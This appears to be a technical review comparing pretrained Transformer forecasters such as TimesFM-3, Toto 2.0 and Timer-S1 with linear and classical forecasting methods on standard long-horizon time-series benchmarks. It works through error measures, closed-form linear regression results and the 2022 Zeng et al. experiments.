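# Pretrained time-series Transformers and simple linear forecasters on long-horizon benchmarks

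## The forecasting task, the benchmarks and the models

A time series is a sequence of measurements over time, usually at regular intervals, such as a factory's hourly electricity use, the daily price of a currency, or the weekly share of patients with flu. Forecasting means estimating how the sequence will continue. For decades, analysts usually used statistical formulas with a few parameters, which they fitted separately to each series. From 2019, researchers also tried the Transformer, the neural network architecture behind large language models. Since 2024, companies and universities have released Transformers that are trained once on a very large, mixed collection of series and can then forecast new ones without further training. The literature calls these time series foundation models, though "pretrained forecasters" is a more literal name.

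The linear forecaster is far simpler. It computes each future value as a weighted sum of past values, with weights fitted to each dataset. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2022) reported in *Are Transformers Effective for Time Series Forecasting?* that a single-layer linear model beat the Transformers of the day on nine public datasets. Researchers have argued ever since about what larger and better-trained Transformers add.

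### One series and its parts

One of the nine datasets, Electricity, holds the hourly consumption of 321 clients from 2012 to 2014. Each client's record is a series of 26,304 values. Suppose the task is to forecast one client's consumption over the next four days. The model takes as input a stretch of recent values, called the look-back window or context. Its length is $L$, which is 336 if the window covers the last two weeks. The number of future steps to forecast is the horizon $H$, here 96.

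The client's consumption record combines a trend, seasonal patterns and noise. *Forecasting in R*, a course by the Monash University statistician Hyndman, defines a trend as a long-term increase or decrease, and a seasonal pattern as a periodic one that is due to the calendar. If the client's business grows, consumption trends upward. If it opens at eight and closes at weekends, the series has a daily season of 24 steps and a weekly one of 168. The remainder, such as the effect of a broken machine, is noise. It can't be predicted from the look-back window, so it limits how accurate any model can be.

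Laglil, Pracca and colleagues (2026), in *Foundation Models and Fine-Tuning*, measure how much of a series is regular by splitting it into trend, season $s$ and remainder $e$. They define the strength of the season as $1 - \mathrm{Var}(e)/\mathrm{Var}(s+e)$. If the remainder has a variance of 4 and season and remainder together have a variance of 20, the strength is 0.8. Replacing the season with the trend in this formula gives the strength of the trend. Across the public series they examined, economic and financial data had the strongest trends, averaging 0.90, and transport data the weakest, at 0.47.

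### The nine long-horizon benchmarks

Most comparisons of linear models and Transformers have used the same nine datasets. Each dataset contains several series recorded in parallel, called variates. The sizes and descriptions below come from Zeng and colleagues.

| Dataset | Contents | Variates | Time steps | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1, ETTh2 | load and oil readings from electricity transformers, 2016–2018 | 7 each | 17,420 | 1 hour |
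| ETTm1, ETTm2 | the same kind of readings, four times an hour | 7 each | 69,680 | 15 minutes |
| Electricity | consumption of 321 clients, 2012–2014 | 321 | 26,304 | 1 hour |
| Traffic | road occupancy on San Francisco freeways, 2015–2016 | 862 | 17,544 | 1 hour |
| Weather | air temperature, humidity and other indicators in Germany, 2020 | 21 | 52,696 | 10 minutes |
| Exchange-Rate | currencies of eight countries | 8 | 7,588 | 1 day |
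| ILI | patients with influenza-like illness in the United States, 2002–2021 | 7 | 966 | 1 week |

Researchers fit a model on the earlier part of each dataset and score it on the later part. The horizons are 96, 192, 336 and 720 steps, except on ILI, where they are 24, 36, 48 and 60. Because the sampling intervals differ, 720 steps cover five days of Weather, thirty days of Electricity and almost two years of Exchange-Rate. Traffic holds about 15 million values and ILI fewer than 7,000. All nine datasets together hold about 26 million, a tiny fraction of the data that pretrained forecasters train on.

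### Three measures of error

The mean squared error, MSE, averages the squared gap between the forecast $\hat{x}$ and the true value $x$ over the horizon:

$$\text{MSE} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H} (\hat{x}_h - x_h)^2$$

Suppose the client uses 30, 34, 40 and 36 kilowatt-hours over four hours, and the forecast is 32, 33, 37 and 36. The forecast misses by 2, 1, 3 and 0, so the mean squared error (MSE) is 3.5. Squaring gives large misses more weight, and the miss of 3 contributes 9 of the 14 units in the sum of squares. On the long-horizon benchmarks, researchers first standardise each series by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. With a standard deviation of 10 kilowatt-hours, the misses become 0.2, 0.1, 0.3 and 0, and the MSE becomes 0.035. A forecast that always equals the series' average then scores about 1, provided that the level and spread of the series have not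 shifted.

The mean absolute scaled error, MASE, measures a forecast against a simple rival. Rob Hyndman and Anne Koehler proposed it in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* (2006). The seasonal version, as the textbook chapter *Evaluating forecast accuracy* gives it, divides the mean absolute error by the average miss, on the training data, of a forecast that repeats the value from one season earlier:

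$$\text{MASE} = \frac{\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h} |\hat{x}_h - x_h|}{\frac{1}{N-m}\sum_{t=m+1}^{N} |x_t - x_{t-m}|}$$

Here $N$ is the length of the training data and $m$ is the length of the season, which is 24 for the client's daily cycle. The mean absolute error in the example is 1.5, so if values in the training data differ from those 24 hours earlier by 3 kilowatt-hours on average, the MASE is 0.5. Some papers then divide a model's MASE by the baseline's MASE on the test period, so a score below 1 means the model beat the baseline.

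MSE and MASE judge a single number per step. Many forecasters instead produce a probability distribution for each step, and the continuous ranked probability score, CRPS, compares the whole distribution with the one value that occurred. With $F(x)$ the forecast probability that the value is at most $x$, and $y$ the true value,

$$\text{CRPS}(F, y) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \left(F(x) - \mathbf{1}\{x \ge y\}\right)^2 dx$$

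In the second hour of the example, the true value was 34. A forecast that puts all its probability on 32 scores 2, which is its absolute error. A forecast that gives even odds to 32 and 36 scores 1, because $F$ is one half between those values and the squared gap is therefore one quarter over four units. Lower scores are better, so here the forecast that spreads its probability around the true value does better than the one that is certain of a wrong value.

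*Distribution accuracy measures*, part of the documentation for the forecasting package fabletools, explains that the CRPS also equals twice the average of another score, the pinball loss, over all quantiles of the forecast. The 0.9 quantile is the value that the outcome should stay below nine times in ten. Its pinball loss is 9 when the outcome lands 10 units above it and only 1 when the outcome lands 10 units below. The CRPS of a model that outputs only a few quantiles can therefore be approximated, and most of the recent pretrained forecasters are trained directly on the pinball loss.

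### Three classical methods

The seasonal naive forecast repeats the last full cycle. For the client with a daily season, the forecast for three o'clock tomorrow and the day after is the value at three o'clock today. The method's only parameter is the length of the season. It ignores any trend and copies yesterday's noise into the forecast. Even so, it is hard to beat by much on a strongly seasonal series, so MASE and several leaderboards measure a model's error relative to its error.

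Exponential smoothing averages the whole history but gives recent values more weight. In its basic form it keeps a running level $\ell_t = \alpha x_t + (1-\alpha)\ell_{t-1}$ and uses the latest level as the forecast. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the last value has a weight of one half, the one before it a quarter, and the next an eighth. Fuller versions also keep a slope for the trend and an offset for each position in the season (24 for the client's day), and update these in the same gradual way. *t0* (Meyer, Sole and colleagues, 2026) describes the general framework, ETS (error, trend and seasonality). The daily profile is an average over many past days, so a single unusual day affects it much less than it affects the seasonal naive forecast.

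ARIMA, short for autoregressive integrated moving average, combines three mechanisms. The "integrated" part replaces the series by its step-to-step changes $d_t = x_t - x_{t-1}$, which removes a trend. The autoregressive part predicts the next change from the last few changes, and the moving-average part adds a correction from the last few forecast errors $\varepsilon$:

$$d_t = \phi_1 d_{t-1} + \dots + \phi_p d_{t-p} + \varepsilon_t + \theta_1 \varepsilon_{t-1} + \dots + \theta_q \varepsilon_{t-q}$$

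If $\phi_1$ is 0.6 and there are no other terms, a rise of 5 kilowatt-hours in the last hour leads to a forecast rise of 3 in the next hour and 1.8 in the one after. The analyst, or a search program such as AutoARIMA, chooses how many terms to include. A seasonal variant, SARIMA, adds terms for the same hour on earlier days. ARIMA and exponential smoothing fit a few parameters to one series at a time. Before pretrained forecasters, practitioners' other main tool was gradient-boosted decision trees, which learn from a table of past values and calendar features. Meyer and colleagues note that these trees appeared in most of the top entries of M5, a large forecasting competition in 2020.

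### One step at a time or the whole horizon at once

A model can forecast the next 96 hours in two ways. In iterated forecasting, it predicts the next hour, appends that prediction to its input as if it were a measurement, and repeats until it has predicted all 96. In direct forecasting, it outputs all 96 values in one computation.

Iterated forecasts accumulate error because each step builds on the mistakes of the steps before. Suppose the client's consumption is 10 kilowatt-hours above its normal level, and the excess actually shrinks by 10% each hour, but the model has estimated 5%. One hour ahead, the model forecasts an excess of 9.5 when the true value is 9, an error of 0.5. Ten hours ahead, it forecasts 6.0 when the true value is 3.5, so the same small mistake in the estimated rate produces an error five times as large. A direct forecaster has separate weights for hour ten and can fit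 that hour separately.

Zeng and colleagues point out that direct forecasts vary more than iterated ones, so iteration is better when the one-step model is very accurate and the horizon is short. Direct forecasting is better when the horizon is long or a good one-step model is hard to obtain.

Pretrained forecasters have also moved from iterative to single-pass forecasting. According to *TimesFM-3* (Jain and Sen, 2026), earlier versions of Google's TimesFM produced a forecast piece by piece and compounded their errors, whereas the current version predicts the whole horizon in a single pass. Khwaja, Lettieri and colleagues (2026), in *Toto 2.0*, made the same change to the forecaster of the monitoring company Datadog. They found single-pass forecasts stable up to a horizon of about 768 steps on artificial signals. For longer horizons, they forecast iteratively in large blocks.

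Liu, Su and colleagues at Tsinghua University and ByteDance argue in *Timer-S1* (2026) that forecasting in a single pass gives distant steps no more computation than near ones, although each distant value depends on all the values in between. Their model sends the forecast through a chain of extra layers, one for each further segment of the forecast, and never feeds its own output back in as input data. Whether long horizons need this is an empirical question, and single-pass models remain strong competitors.

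### How a Transformer forecaster works

Timer-S1 first rescales the look-back window by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, then reverses both operations on the finished forecast. The same weights can therefore forecast series of very different sizes, such as the electricity use of a household and of a steelworks.

Next the model cuts the window into patches, which are short runs of consecutive values. TimesFM-3, Toto 2.0 and t0 all use patches of 32 values, so a window of 512 hours becomes 16 patches. A small network turns each patch into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers. These vectors are the model's tokens, like words in a language model. Patches greatly reduce computation because attention, the next operation, relates every token to every other. With 16 patches there are 256 pairs, compared with 262,144 for 512 single values. *Time-MoE* (Shi, Wang and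 colleagues, 2024) instead keeps one token per value to avoid losing detail. The first version of Amazon's Chronos sorted values into fixed intervals and treated each interval as a word. Laglil and colleagues observe that this works poorly for series with a strong trend because the range of possible forecasts is fixed in advance.

Attention replaces each token's vector by a weighted average over the tokens. For token $i$ the weight on token $j$ is

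$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{j'} \exp(q_i \cdot k_{j'} / \sqrt{d})}$$

where $q_i$ and $k_j$ are vectors of length $d$ that the network computes from the two tokens with matrices it acquired in training. If the latest patch covers a Monday morning, a suitable pair of matrices would give a large weight to last Monday's patch. In a linear forecaster the weight on the value from a week ago is a constant after fitting. In a Transformer that weight depends on the contents of the window, and so the model can in principle apply different rules to different series. Attention by itself takes no account of order, so the network also needs information about each patch's position. A full Transformer stacks many such layers, with a small nonlinear network after each. Toto 2.0, TimesFM-3 and t0 alternate attention along time with attention across variates, which lets one series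 inform the forecast of another.

The last layer, the output head, converts the final vectors into forecast values. In Toto 2.0 and TimesFM-3, it gives nine quantiles, from the 10th to the 90th percentile, for every future step. The median can serve as the point forecast.

Pretraining sets a model's weights by repeatedly hiding part of a time series, comparing the model's forecast with the hidden values, and adjusting the weights to reduce the loss. The training data is a large, mixed collection of series. Time-MoE trained on 309 billion data points, 90% of them from nature datasets such as weather records. Timer-S1 and TimesFM-3 each trained on more than a trillion. The three largest Toto 2.0 models trained on 5.04 trillion, about 200,000 times the contents of the nine benchmarks. Of that mix, 57.5% was synthetic, and the rest came from Datadog's monitoring of its own computers.

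A user can then apply the model zero-shot, giving it the client's last 512 hours and getting a forecast without changing any weights. Fine-tuning instead continues the training on the earlier part of the target dataset, adjusting either every weight or only a small add-on. LoRA, a common add-on method, freezes the original weight matrix and trains a correction that is the product of two narrow matrices. For a 768 by 768 matrix, a rank-8 correction has 12,288 trainable numbers, compared with 589,824 in the full matrix. Comparisons with linear forecasters must separate zero-shot use from fine-tuning, because a linear forecaster always trains on the target dataset, unlike a zero-shot model.

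### Sizes

| Model | Parameters | Source |
|---|---|---|
| DLinear, a linear forecaster, horizon 720 | 0.14 million (window 96) to 0.49 million (window 336) | Zeng and colleagues |
| Informer, Autoformer and FEDformer, Transformers of 2021–2022 that train on one dataset | 14 to 21 million | Zeng and colleagues |
| TimesFM-3 | 330 million | Jain and Sen |
| Time-MoE, largest version | 2.4 billion (1.1 billion active) | Shi and colleagues |
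| Toto 2.0, five versions | 4 million to 2.5 billion | Khwaja and colleagues |
| Timer-S1 | 8.3 billion (0.75 billion active) | Liu and colleagues |

DLinear has two weights for each pair of input and output steps, plus a few constants. "Active" parameters are those that a mixture-of-experts model uses for any one token. Each layer of such a model contains several alternative sub-networks, and each token passes through only some of them. Timer-S1 stores more than three times as many parameters as the largest Toto 2.0 but uses fewer per token. The largest model here has about 17,000 times as many parameters as the larger DLinear.

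### Two questions

Comparing these models raises two questions. The practical one is which model forecasts a given series with the lower error, for a given window and horizon, and by how much. The other is what a win or a loss would show about learning. If a pretrained forecaster beats a linear one on Electricity, it may have identified the kind of series and applied a suitable rule. It may instead have arrived at much the same weighted sum as the linear model, with less noise in the weights, or its pretraining data may have contained the benchmark. These explanations predict very different results on the next dataset.

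A larger model's failure to beat a linear one is also hard to interpret. Zeng and colleagues suspect that long-range forecasting is feasible only for series with a fairly clear trend and period, which a linear model can already extract. If they are right, a larger model has little to gain on such data, and we cannot infer from its results there how it would do on a series that follows a more complicated rule.

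Even the practical question is hard to settle on published benchmarks. *Foundation or Formula?* (2026), which compares TimesFM-3 with classical methods, notes that test data overlap with pretraining data and that critics have faulted the evaluations for comparing the new models with poorly tuned classical ones. Its experiments use artificial series with a known rule, which cannot have been in any training collection. It concedes that this design can show what the model does but not why, since none of the 330 million parameters has a meaning of its own.

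## What a linear forecaster computes and how far it can be tuned

A linear forecaster is a table of fixed weights. If the column $x$ holds the last $L$ values of one series and $\hat{x}$ holds the forecast for the next $H$ steps, then

$$\hat{x} = Wx, \qquad \hat{x}_h = \sum_{i=1}^{L} W_{hi}\,x_i$$

where $W$ has $H$ rows and $L$ columns. Row 30 contains the weights for the value 30 steps ahead, and no other row affects that value. With a window of 336 hours and a horizon of 96, $W$ has 32,256 weights. Most versions also add a constant to each step. In the models of Zeng and colleagues, all variates share $W$. On Electricity, one matrix therefore serves all 321 clients, and the forecast for each client draws only on that client's own past.

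### Cycles and trends

Suppose a client's load repeats every 24 hours, with independent noise of variance $s$ on top. A row of $W$ can put a weight of 1 on the latest value at the same hour of the day and 0 on everything else, which is the seasonal naive forecast. Its error is the new noise minus the copied noise, with variance $2s$. The row can instead put a weight of $1/k$ on the same hour in each of the last $k$ days. The old noise then averages out to a variance of $s/k$, and the error variance is

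$$s + \frac{s}{k} = s\left(1 + \frac{1}{k}\right)$$

A window of 96 hours holds four cycles and gives an error of $1.25s$. A window of 336 hours holds fourteen and gives $1.07s$, and 720 hours give $1.03s$. No forecaster can get below $s$, so on a series like this one, a larger model can lower the error of a linear model with two weeks of history by at most 7%. Going from 96 to 336 hours lowers the error by 14% without any change to the model. Zeng and colleagues gave their linear models 336 steps and the Transformers 96, because linear models underfit on short windows and the Transformers of the time tended to overfit on long ones.

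Li, Qi and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Long-term Time Series Forecasting*, proved the noise-free version of this result for any period that fits into the window. Copying the value from one cycle back forecasts the series exactly, as does copying from two or three cycles back or using any mixture of these copies whose coefficients add up to 1. An even average is better than the other mixtures only when there is noise. The weights depend only on the period, not on the shape or size of the cycle. When Li and colleagues trained a single linear layer on ETTh1, its weights showed a pattern that repeated every 24 steps. When they trained a network with a second layer, the weights of each layer looked chaotic, but the product of the two matched the weights of the single layer.

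A linear forecaster can also continue a straight line exactly. The forecast $h$ steps ahead is $(1+h)x_L - h\,x_{L-1}$, so if the last two values are 50 and 52, the forecast three steps ahead is $4 \times 52 - 3 \times 50 = 58$. With noise, these weights inflate the error variance at 96 steps to more than 18,000 times $s$. The forecast from a least-squares line through all 336 values is also a weighted sum of the window, and its error variance at the same distance is $1.02s$. For a daily cycle on top of a straight trend, doubling the value from 24 hours before the target and subtracting the value from 48 hours before it gives an exact forecast.

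In practice, however, Li and colleagues found that a linear layer fitted a simulated trend poorly, with or without the added constant. Suitable weights exist, so the problem is in the training. They point out that gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps, couples changes in the weights to changes in the constant. The layer predicted the trend accurately once they added the reversible rescaling of each window that Timer-S1 also uses.

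Cycles and trends are both special cases of a linear recurrence, a rule that computes each value as a fixed weighted sum of earlier ones. Any series that follows such a rule is a sum of terms of the form $r^t$, where the numbers $r$, which may be complex, are the characteristic roots of the rule. A root of 1 gives a constant level, and the same root occurring twice gives a straight line. A pair of complex roots of size one gives a wave, and roots smaller than one give a decay. Row $h$ of $W$ forecasts the term $r^t$ exactly if

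$$r^{L+h} = \sum_{i=1}^{L} W_{hi}\, r^i$$

and because the forecast is linear, a row that is exact for several such terms is exact for any sum of them. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Characteristic Root Analysis and Regularization for Linear Time Series Forecasting*, showed that on noise-free data these roots govern the long-run behaviour of a linear model.

Roots also determine how much history a shared matrix needs. A cycle of arbitrary shape has as many roots as steps, so one variate with a 24-hour period and another with a 30-hour period have 24 and 30 roots, of which six coincide. A single matrix that forecasts the next step exactly for both needs a window of at least $24 + 30 - 6 = 48$ hours, although 30 hours is enough for either alone. This fits the experiments of Li and colleagues, in which linear models forecast poorly when variates had different periods, and longer windows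 helped.

### A series that defeats every linear forecaster

Some simple rules are out of reach for any choice of weights. Take a threshold process, in which the rule for the next value changes when the series crosses a certain level:

$$x_{t+1} = \begin{cases} 1 + 2x_t & \text{if } x_t < 0 \\ 1 - 2x_t & \text{if } x_t \ge 0 \end{cases}$$

Consider a series in which each value is 1 minus twice the absolute value of the previous one. Starting at 0.31, it runs 0.38, 0.24, 0.52, −0.04, 0.92, −0.84, and always stays between −1 and 1. A value and its negative lead to the same future, and over a long run the values spread evenly across the range, so the correlation between any value and any later one is zero. The best linear forecast is therefore the series average, whatever the window length, and its standardised MSE is 1. A model that has learned the rule makes no error one step ahead.

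Even the correct rule would not help for long, because each step doubles any error in the starting value. An error of 0.001 grows to about 1 after ten steps. A nonlinear model has an advantage at long horizons only if the nonlinear rule has a lasting effect. Suppose a safety switch cuts a pump's power for four days whenever a reading is far too high or far too low. If both happen equally often, the reading has no correlation with the later load, and a linear model gives it no weight. A nonlinear model can treat both extremes alike and forecast the outage. Zeng and colleagues themselves expect a single linear layer to have difficulty with change points, where the behaviour of a series shifts abruptly.

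On series that follow a linear recurrence plus noise, a more flexible model has no advantage over a linear one. *Why Do Transformers Fail to Forecast Time Series In-Context?* (2025) proves this for Transformers with linear self-attention, a simplified attention that leaves out the exponential. Even with the best parameters, their expected MSE is strictly higher than that of classical linear predictors for any finite context, and the gap shrinks no faster than $1/n$ as the context length $n$ grows. The proof does not cover the full attention used in the pretrained forecasters.

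### Why the popular variants are one regression

Zeng and colleagues proposed two variants of the plain linear model. DLinear first smooths the window with a moving average over 25 steps to get the trend. It multiplies the trend by one matrix and the remainder by another, then adds the two forecasts. This takes $2HL$ weights, or 64,512 for a window of 336 and a horizon of 96. NLinear subtracts the last value of the window from every value, applies a single matrix, and adds the last value back. It is meant for series whose level shifts between the training and test periods.

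Toner and Darlow (2024), in *An Analysis of Linear Time Series Forecasting Models*, proved that the doubled weights of DLinear add nothing to what it can compute. The moving average is itself a matrix, $D$. If $B$ is the matrix for the remainder and $C$ the one for the trend, the forecast is

$$B(x - Dx) + C\,Dx = (B - BD + CD)\,x$$

which is a single matrix times the window. Conversely, setting $B = C = W$ turns DLinear into any plain linear model one likes. In NLinear, subtracting the last value and adding it back forces the weights in each row to add up to 1, as they did in every cycle and trend example above. If the whole window moves up by 5 kilowatt-hours, the forecast moves up by 5 as well.

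The same argument also holds for two other well-known models, RLinear and FITS. RLinear, from Li and colleagues, adds reversible normalisation to a linear layer, while FITS applies its weights to the frequencies of the window.

| Model | What it can compute | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, DLinear, FITS (if $L \ge H-2$) | $Wx + b$ | none |
| NLinear | $Wx + b$ | each row of $W$ adds up to 1 |
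| RLinear, FITS with normalisation | $Wx + b\,\sigma(x)$ | each row of $W$ adds up to 1 |

Here $b$ is a column of constants and $\sigma(x)$ is the standard deviation of the window. The models in the last row are linear regressions with $\sigma(x)$ as an extra input, so they are not strictly linear in the window.

Minimising the squared error of a linear regression is a convex problem, with a single best solution if the data are varied enough. Toner and Darlow therefore expected all the variants within a class to converge to the same weights. They trained four variants on ETTh1 with a window of 720 and a horizon of 336, and after 50 passes through the data the weight matrices were nearly identical. The constants in FITS still differed because its Fourier transform slows their training.

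The best weights also follow directly from a formula. If each row of $X$ is one training window and each row of $Y$ the values that came after it, then

$$W^\top = (X^\top X)^{-1} X^\top Y$$

On eight datasets and four horizons, with a window of 720, this closed-form solution had a lower error than the models trained by gradient descent in 23 of 32 settings. The differences were mostly small. On ETTm1 at a horizon of 96, for instance, its error was 0.306, and the trained models had errors between 0.310 and 0.314.

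Normalisation mattered far more than the choice of variant. On ETTh2 at 720 steps, the unconstrained closed-form solution had an MSE of 0.900 and the normalised one 0.380. ETTh2 is small, and an unconstrained fit apparently learns relations between the level of the series and its future values that no longer hold in the test period. The exact solution can also forecast poorly where the data contain little signal. On Exchange-Rate at 720 steps, it had an MSE of 1.392 without normalisation, against about 0.72 for a plain linear layer that stopped training early. The variants can compute nearly the same functions, but on small or drifting datasets the constraints and the stopping point determine which function is learned.

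### The cost of a longer window

A longer window averages away more noise, but it also has more weights to estimate. A rule of thumb from regression theory is that fitting $p$ weights on $n$ independent examples multiplies the error by about $1 + p/n$. Suppose someone fits a separate model to one client's hourly data for a year, which gives at most 8,760 examples. Lengthening the window from 336 to 720 hours lowers the noise factor from 1.07 to 1.03 but raises the estimation factor from 1.04 to 1.08. The total error goes from about $1.11s$ to $1.12s$, so the extra history doesn't help. If all 321 clients share the matrix and their noise is independent, the estimation factor is practically 1 and the longer window has the lower error. Sharing $W$ is therefore a sensible default, although it only works well if the clients follow similar rules.

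Wang and colleagues describe the same problem in terms of roots. A daily cycle needs 24 roots, but a row of 336 weights has room for hundreds, and models fitted to noisy data tend to have spurious roots that describe only the noise. More data helps, but the amount needed is disproportionately large. They therefore propose restricting the matrix. Every forecast of a daily cycle depends on 24 numbers, one for each hour of the day, so the ideal $W$ is the product of a 96 by 24 and a 24 by 336 matrix. That makes 10,368 weights instead of 32,256. Two of their methods reduce the rank of $W$ in this way. A third, Root Purge, adds a training term that pushes the matrix towards mapping noise to zero. According to their 2026 conference slides, Root Purge improves accuracy for a wide range of settings of that term, and separate matrices for each variate helped only with Root Purge.

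Another way to average over more cycles is to remove the cycle from the window. *TS-RSI* (2026) uses a closed-form version of CycleNet, a linear model that subtracts the training mean for each position in the cycle from the window, applies $W$ to the remainder, and adds the means back to the forecast. With 500 days of training data, the noise factor for the daily profile falls to 1.002 regardless of the window length. The user has to choose the cycle length, which defaults to 24 steps for the hourly ETT sets and 168 for Electricity and Traffic. The method relies on a stable cycle, because a profile averaged over two years is wrong for a client who changed opening hours last month.

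### Searching the settings

How much is left to gain by tuning? Huang, Xu and Darlow (2026), in *How Good Can Linear Models Be for Time-Series Forecasting?*, made the most thorough attempt so far. They used ridge regression, which adds a penalty on large weights to the squared error and still has a closed-form solution:

$$W^\top = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1} X^\top Y$$

A larger $\lambda$ shrinks the weights closer to zero, which limits how much they can fit noise. Huang and colleagues searched over $\lambda$, the window length, the normalisation and the data augmentation method on eight benchmarks.

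The best window length depended strongly on the series. In a power law fitted to the best window as a function of the horizon, the exponent was +0.46 on ETTm2, so going from 96 to 720 steps ahead makes the best window about 2.5 times as long. On Exchange-Rate and Traffic the exponent was −0.19, so the same change makes the best window about a third shorter. Longer horizons therefore don't always need more history, contrary to common advice. The best normalisation almost always used only the most recent part of the window, which makes sense if the level drifts, since the mean of the last few days is then a better guide than the mean of a month. The best settings often differed between series in the same dataset. The best degree of sharing ranged from one matrix for all series to one for each.

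With these settings, ridge regression beat earlier linear models in most combinations of dataset and horizon, and beat the Transformer, MLP (multilayer perceptron) and CNN (convolutional network) baselines on six of the eight benchmarks. A public listing of the results gives one MSE per dataset and doesn't specify the horizon, but the values are consistent with a horizon of 96. The table compares them with the 96-step errors of Toner and Darlow's normalised closed-form solution.

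| Dataset | Closed form, window 720 (Toner and Darlow) | Ridge with searched settings (Huang and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | 0.375 | 0.369 |
| ETTh2 | 0.270 | 0.268 |
| ETTm1 | 0.307 | 0.297 |
| ETTm2 | 0.162 | 0.160 |
| Electricity | 0.133 | 0.130 |
| Traffic | 0.385 | 0.379 |
| Weather | 0.141 | 0.141 |
| Exchange-Rate | 0.086 | 0.081 |

If the horizon is indeed 96, the whole search lowered the error by between 0 and 6%. Most of the improvement since 2022 came before the search, from longer windows and exact solutions. DLinear with a window of 336 scored 0.176 on Weather and 0.410 on Traffic. The linear forecaster seems close to its limit at this horizon, and the remaining error is either noise or structure that fixed weights cannot capture. I would not assume the same for 720 steps, where the closed-form errors on the small datasets are much larger and the penalty has more to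 correct.

 

Careful tuning also helps on other datasets. *Linear Regression as a Litmus Test for Time Series Forecasting Benchmarks* reports that on GIFT-Eval, a newer and broader benchmark collection, a well-tuned plain linear regression outperformed both the pretrained Chronos Base and iTransformer, a Transformer trained on the target dataset.

### OLinear and vLinear

Two recent models have "linear" in their names but compute much more than a weighted sum of the window. *OLinear* (2025) presents a "linear-based" model that forecasts many variates together. It first multiplies each series by an orthogonal matrix that makes the transformed values uncorrelated. In a strictly linear forecaster, the next matrix could absorb this invertible transform, as with FITS, so the step can matter only by changing how a model trains or in combination with nonlinear layers. OLinear also replaces attention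 between variates with a learned weight matrix that is the same for every input.

*vLinear* (Yue, Guo et al., 2026) keeps the orthogonal transform and simplifies how variates are mixed. OLinear needs a weight for every pair of variates, or 743,044 weights for the 862 sensors in Traffic. vLinear learns one weight per variate, computes one weighted average over all the variates, and passes that average to each variate. Its new training objective, based on a method for turning random noise into data step by step, gives more weight to the near future.

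The mixing step in vLinear is linear because its weights do not depend on the input, but the model as a whole is nonlinear. Between mixing steps, every series passes through a two-layer neural network and a normalisation that divides by the spread of the values. In effect, vLinear is a Transformer with constant weights in place of attention, so its results provide little evidence about what a linear forecaster can do.

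Yue and colleagues report that vLinear has lower errors than DLinear on every long-horizon dataset where both were tested, with an average MSE over the four horizons of 0.153 on Electricity against 0.212. However, DLinear averaged 0.166 on Electricity in the experiments of Zeng and colleagues, which suggests that the vLinear comparison used a shorter window. The normalised closed form of Toner and Darlow, with a window of 720, averages 0.162 on Electricity. It has a lower average error than vLinear on ETTm1, ETTm2, ETTh2, Weather and Traffic, and a higher one on ETTh1, Electricity and Exchange-Rate. vLinear might well improve with a longer window too, so these figures don't show which of the two designs is better, but much of vLinear's lead over DLinear could come from the window length.

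## Experiments with Transformers trained from scratch

Between 2019 and 2022, researchers trained Transformer forecasters from scratch, starting with random weights and using only the dataset to be forecast. Their papers reported large gains over older methods. Zeng and colleagues noticed that the older methods in these comparisons all forecast iteratively and accumulated errors, while most of the Transformers forecast the whole horizon directly. They suspected that most of the gains came from direct forecasting rather than attention. To test this as simply as possible, they used a single linear layer that forecasts directly.

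### The comparison of 2022

Zeng and colleagues compared three linear models (Linear, DLinear and NLinear) with five Transformers on the nine long-horizon benchmarks. To save computation, LogTrans and Pyraformer compute attention only between selected pairs of time steps, and Informer computes only part of the attention matrix. Autoformer separates trend from seasonality inside the network and compares whole stretches of the series instead of single steps. FEDformer, usually the best of the five, builds on that separation and works on a random selection of frequencies. The table gives the MSE for eight of the 36 combinations of dataset and horizon. Its last column is for a forecast that repeats the final value of the input window.

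| Dataset, horizon | DLinear | NLinear | FEDformer | Informer | Last value repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity, 96 | 0.140 | 0.141 | 0.193 | 0.274 | 1.588 |
| Traffic, 96 | 0.410 | 0.410 | 0.587 | 0.719 | 2.723 |
| Weather, 96 | 0.176 | 0.182 | 0.217 | 0.300 | 0.259 |
| ETTh1, 96 | 0.375 | 0.374 | 0.376 | 0.865 | 1.295 |
| ETTh2, 720 | 0.605 | 0.394 | 0.463 | 3.647 | 0.588 |
| ILI, 24 | 2.215 | 1.683 | 3.228 | 5.764 | 6.587 |
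| Exchange-Rate, 96 | 0.081 | 0.089 | 0.148 | 0.847 | 0.081 |
| Exchange-Rate, 720 | 0.643 | 1.033 | 1.195 | 2.478 | 0.823 |

In 21 of the 36 settings, the best linear model's error was 20 to 48% lower than the best Transformer's. The lead was smallest on ETTh1, at less than 1% for 96 steps and 13% for 720. Picking the best of three linear models in each setting gives them an advantage, but this matters little because NLinear alone beat every Transformer in all 36. The one apparent exception in the printed results is an MSE of 1.420 for Pyraformer on ILI at 24 weeks. This must be a misprint, because the mean absolute error beside it is 2.012 and an MSE can't be smaller than the square of the mean absolute error. A more serious concern is that the linear models had 336 steps of history and the Transformers had 96.

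On Exchange-Rate, repeating the last value beat every Transformer at every horizon, with an error 31 to 45% below FEDformer's. Zeng and colleagues think that the Transformers fitted sudden jumps in the training data and so forecast trends that did not continue. The same baseline also beat NLinear at all four horizons, and DLinear was ahead only at 192 and 720 steps. Daily exchange rates give a forecaster very little to learn beyond the latest value, so although a high error there can indicate that a model fits noise, a low error is weak evidence that it has learned anything.

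### Longer windows and scrambled ones

Zeng and colleagues then varied the input window from 24 to 720 hours while forecasting the next 720 hours of Traffic and Electricity. The linear models' error fell steeply as the window grew, while the Transformers' error stayed level or rose. The pattern held on most of the other benchmarks, though on Exchange-Rate the linear models gained nothing from more history either. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the Transformers fitted noise in the longer windows. They ran each Transformer with its default settings, so the results apply to the designs as published and don't show whether the same components, arranged differently, could use a month of data.

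A related test replaced the latest 96 input steps with the 96 before them and kept the forecast period the same. FEDformer's error on Electricity rose only from 0.251 to 0.265, and Autoformer's error on Traffic did not rise at all. Zeng and colleagues concluded that the models pick up little more than the general shape of the cycle. However, they ran no linear model in this test. On a series with a stable cycle, an older window is almost as good as a recent one, so a good forecaster should also lose little accuracy.

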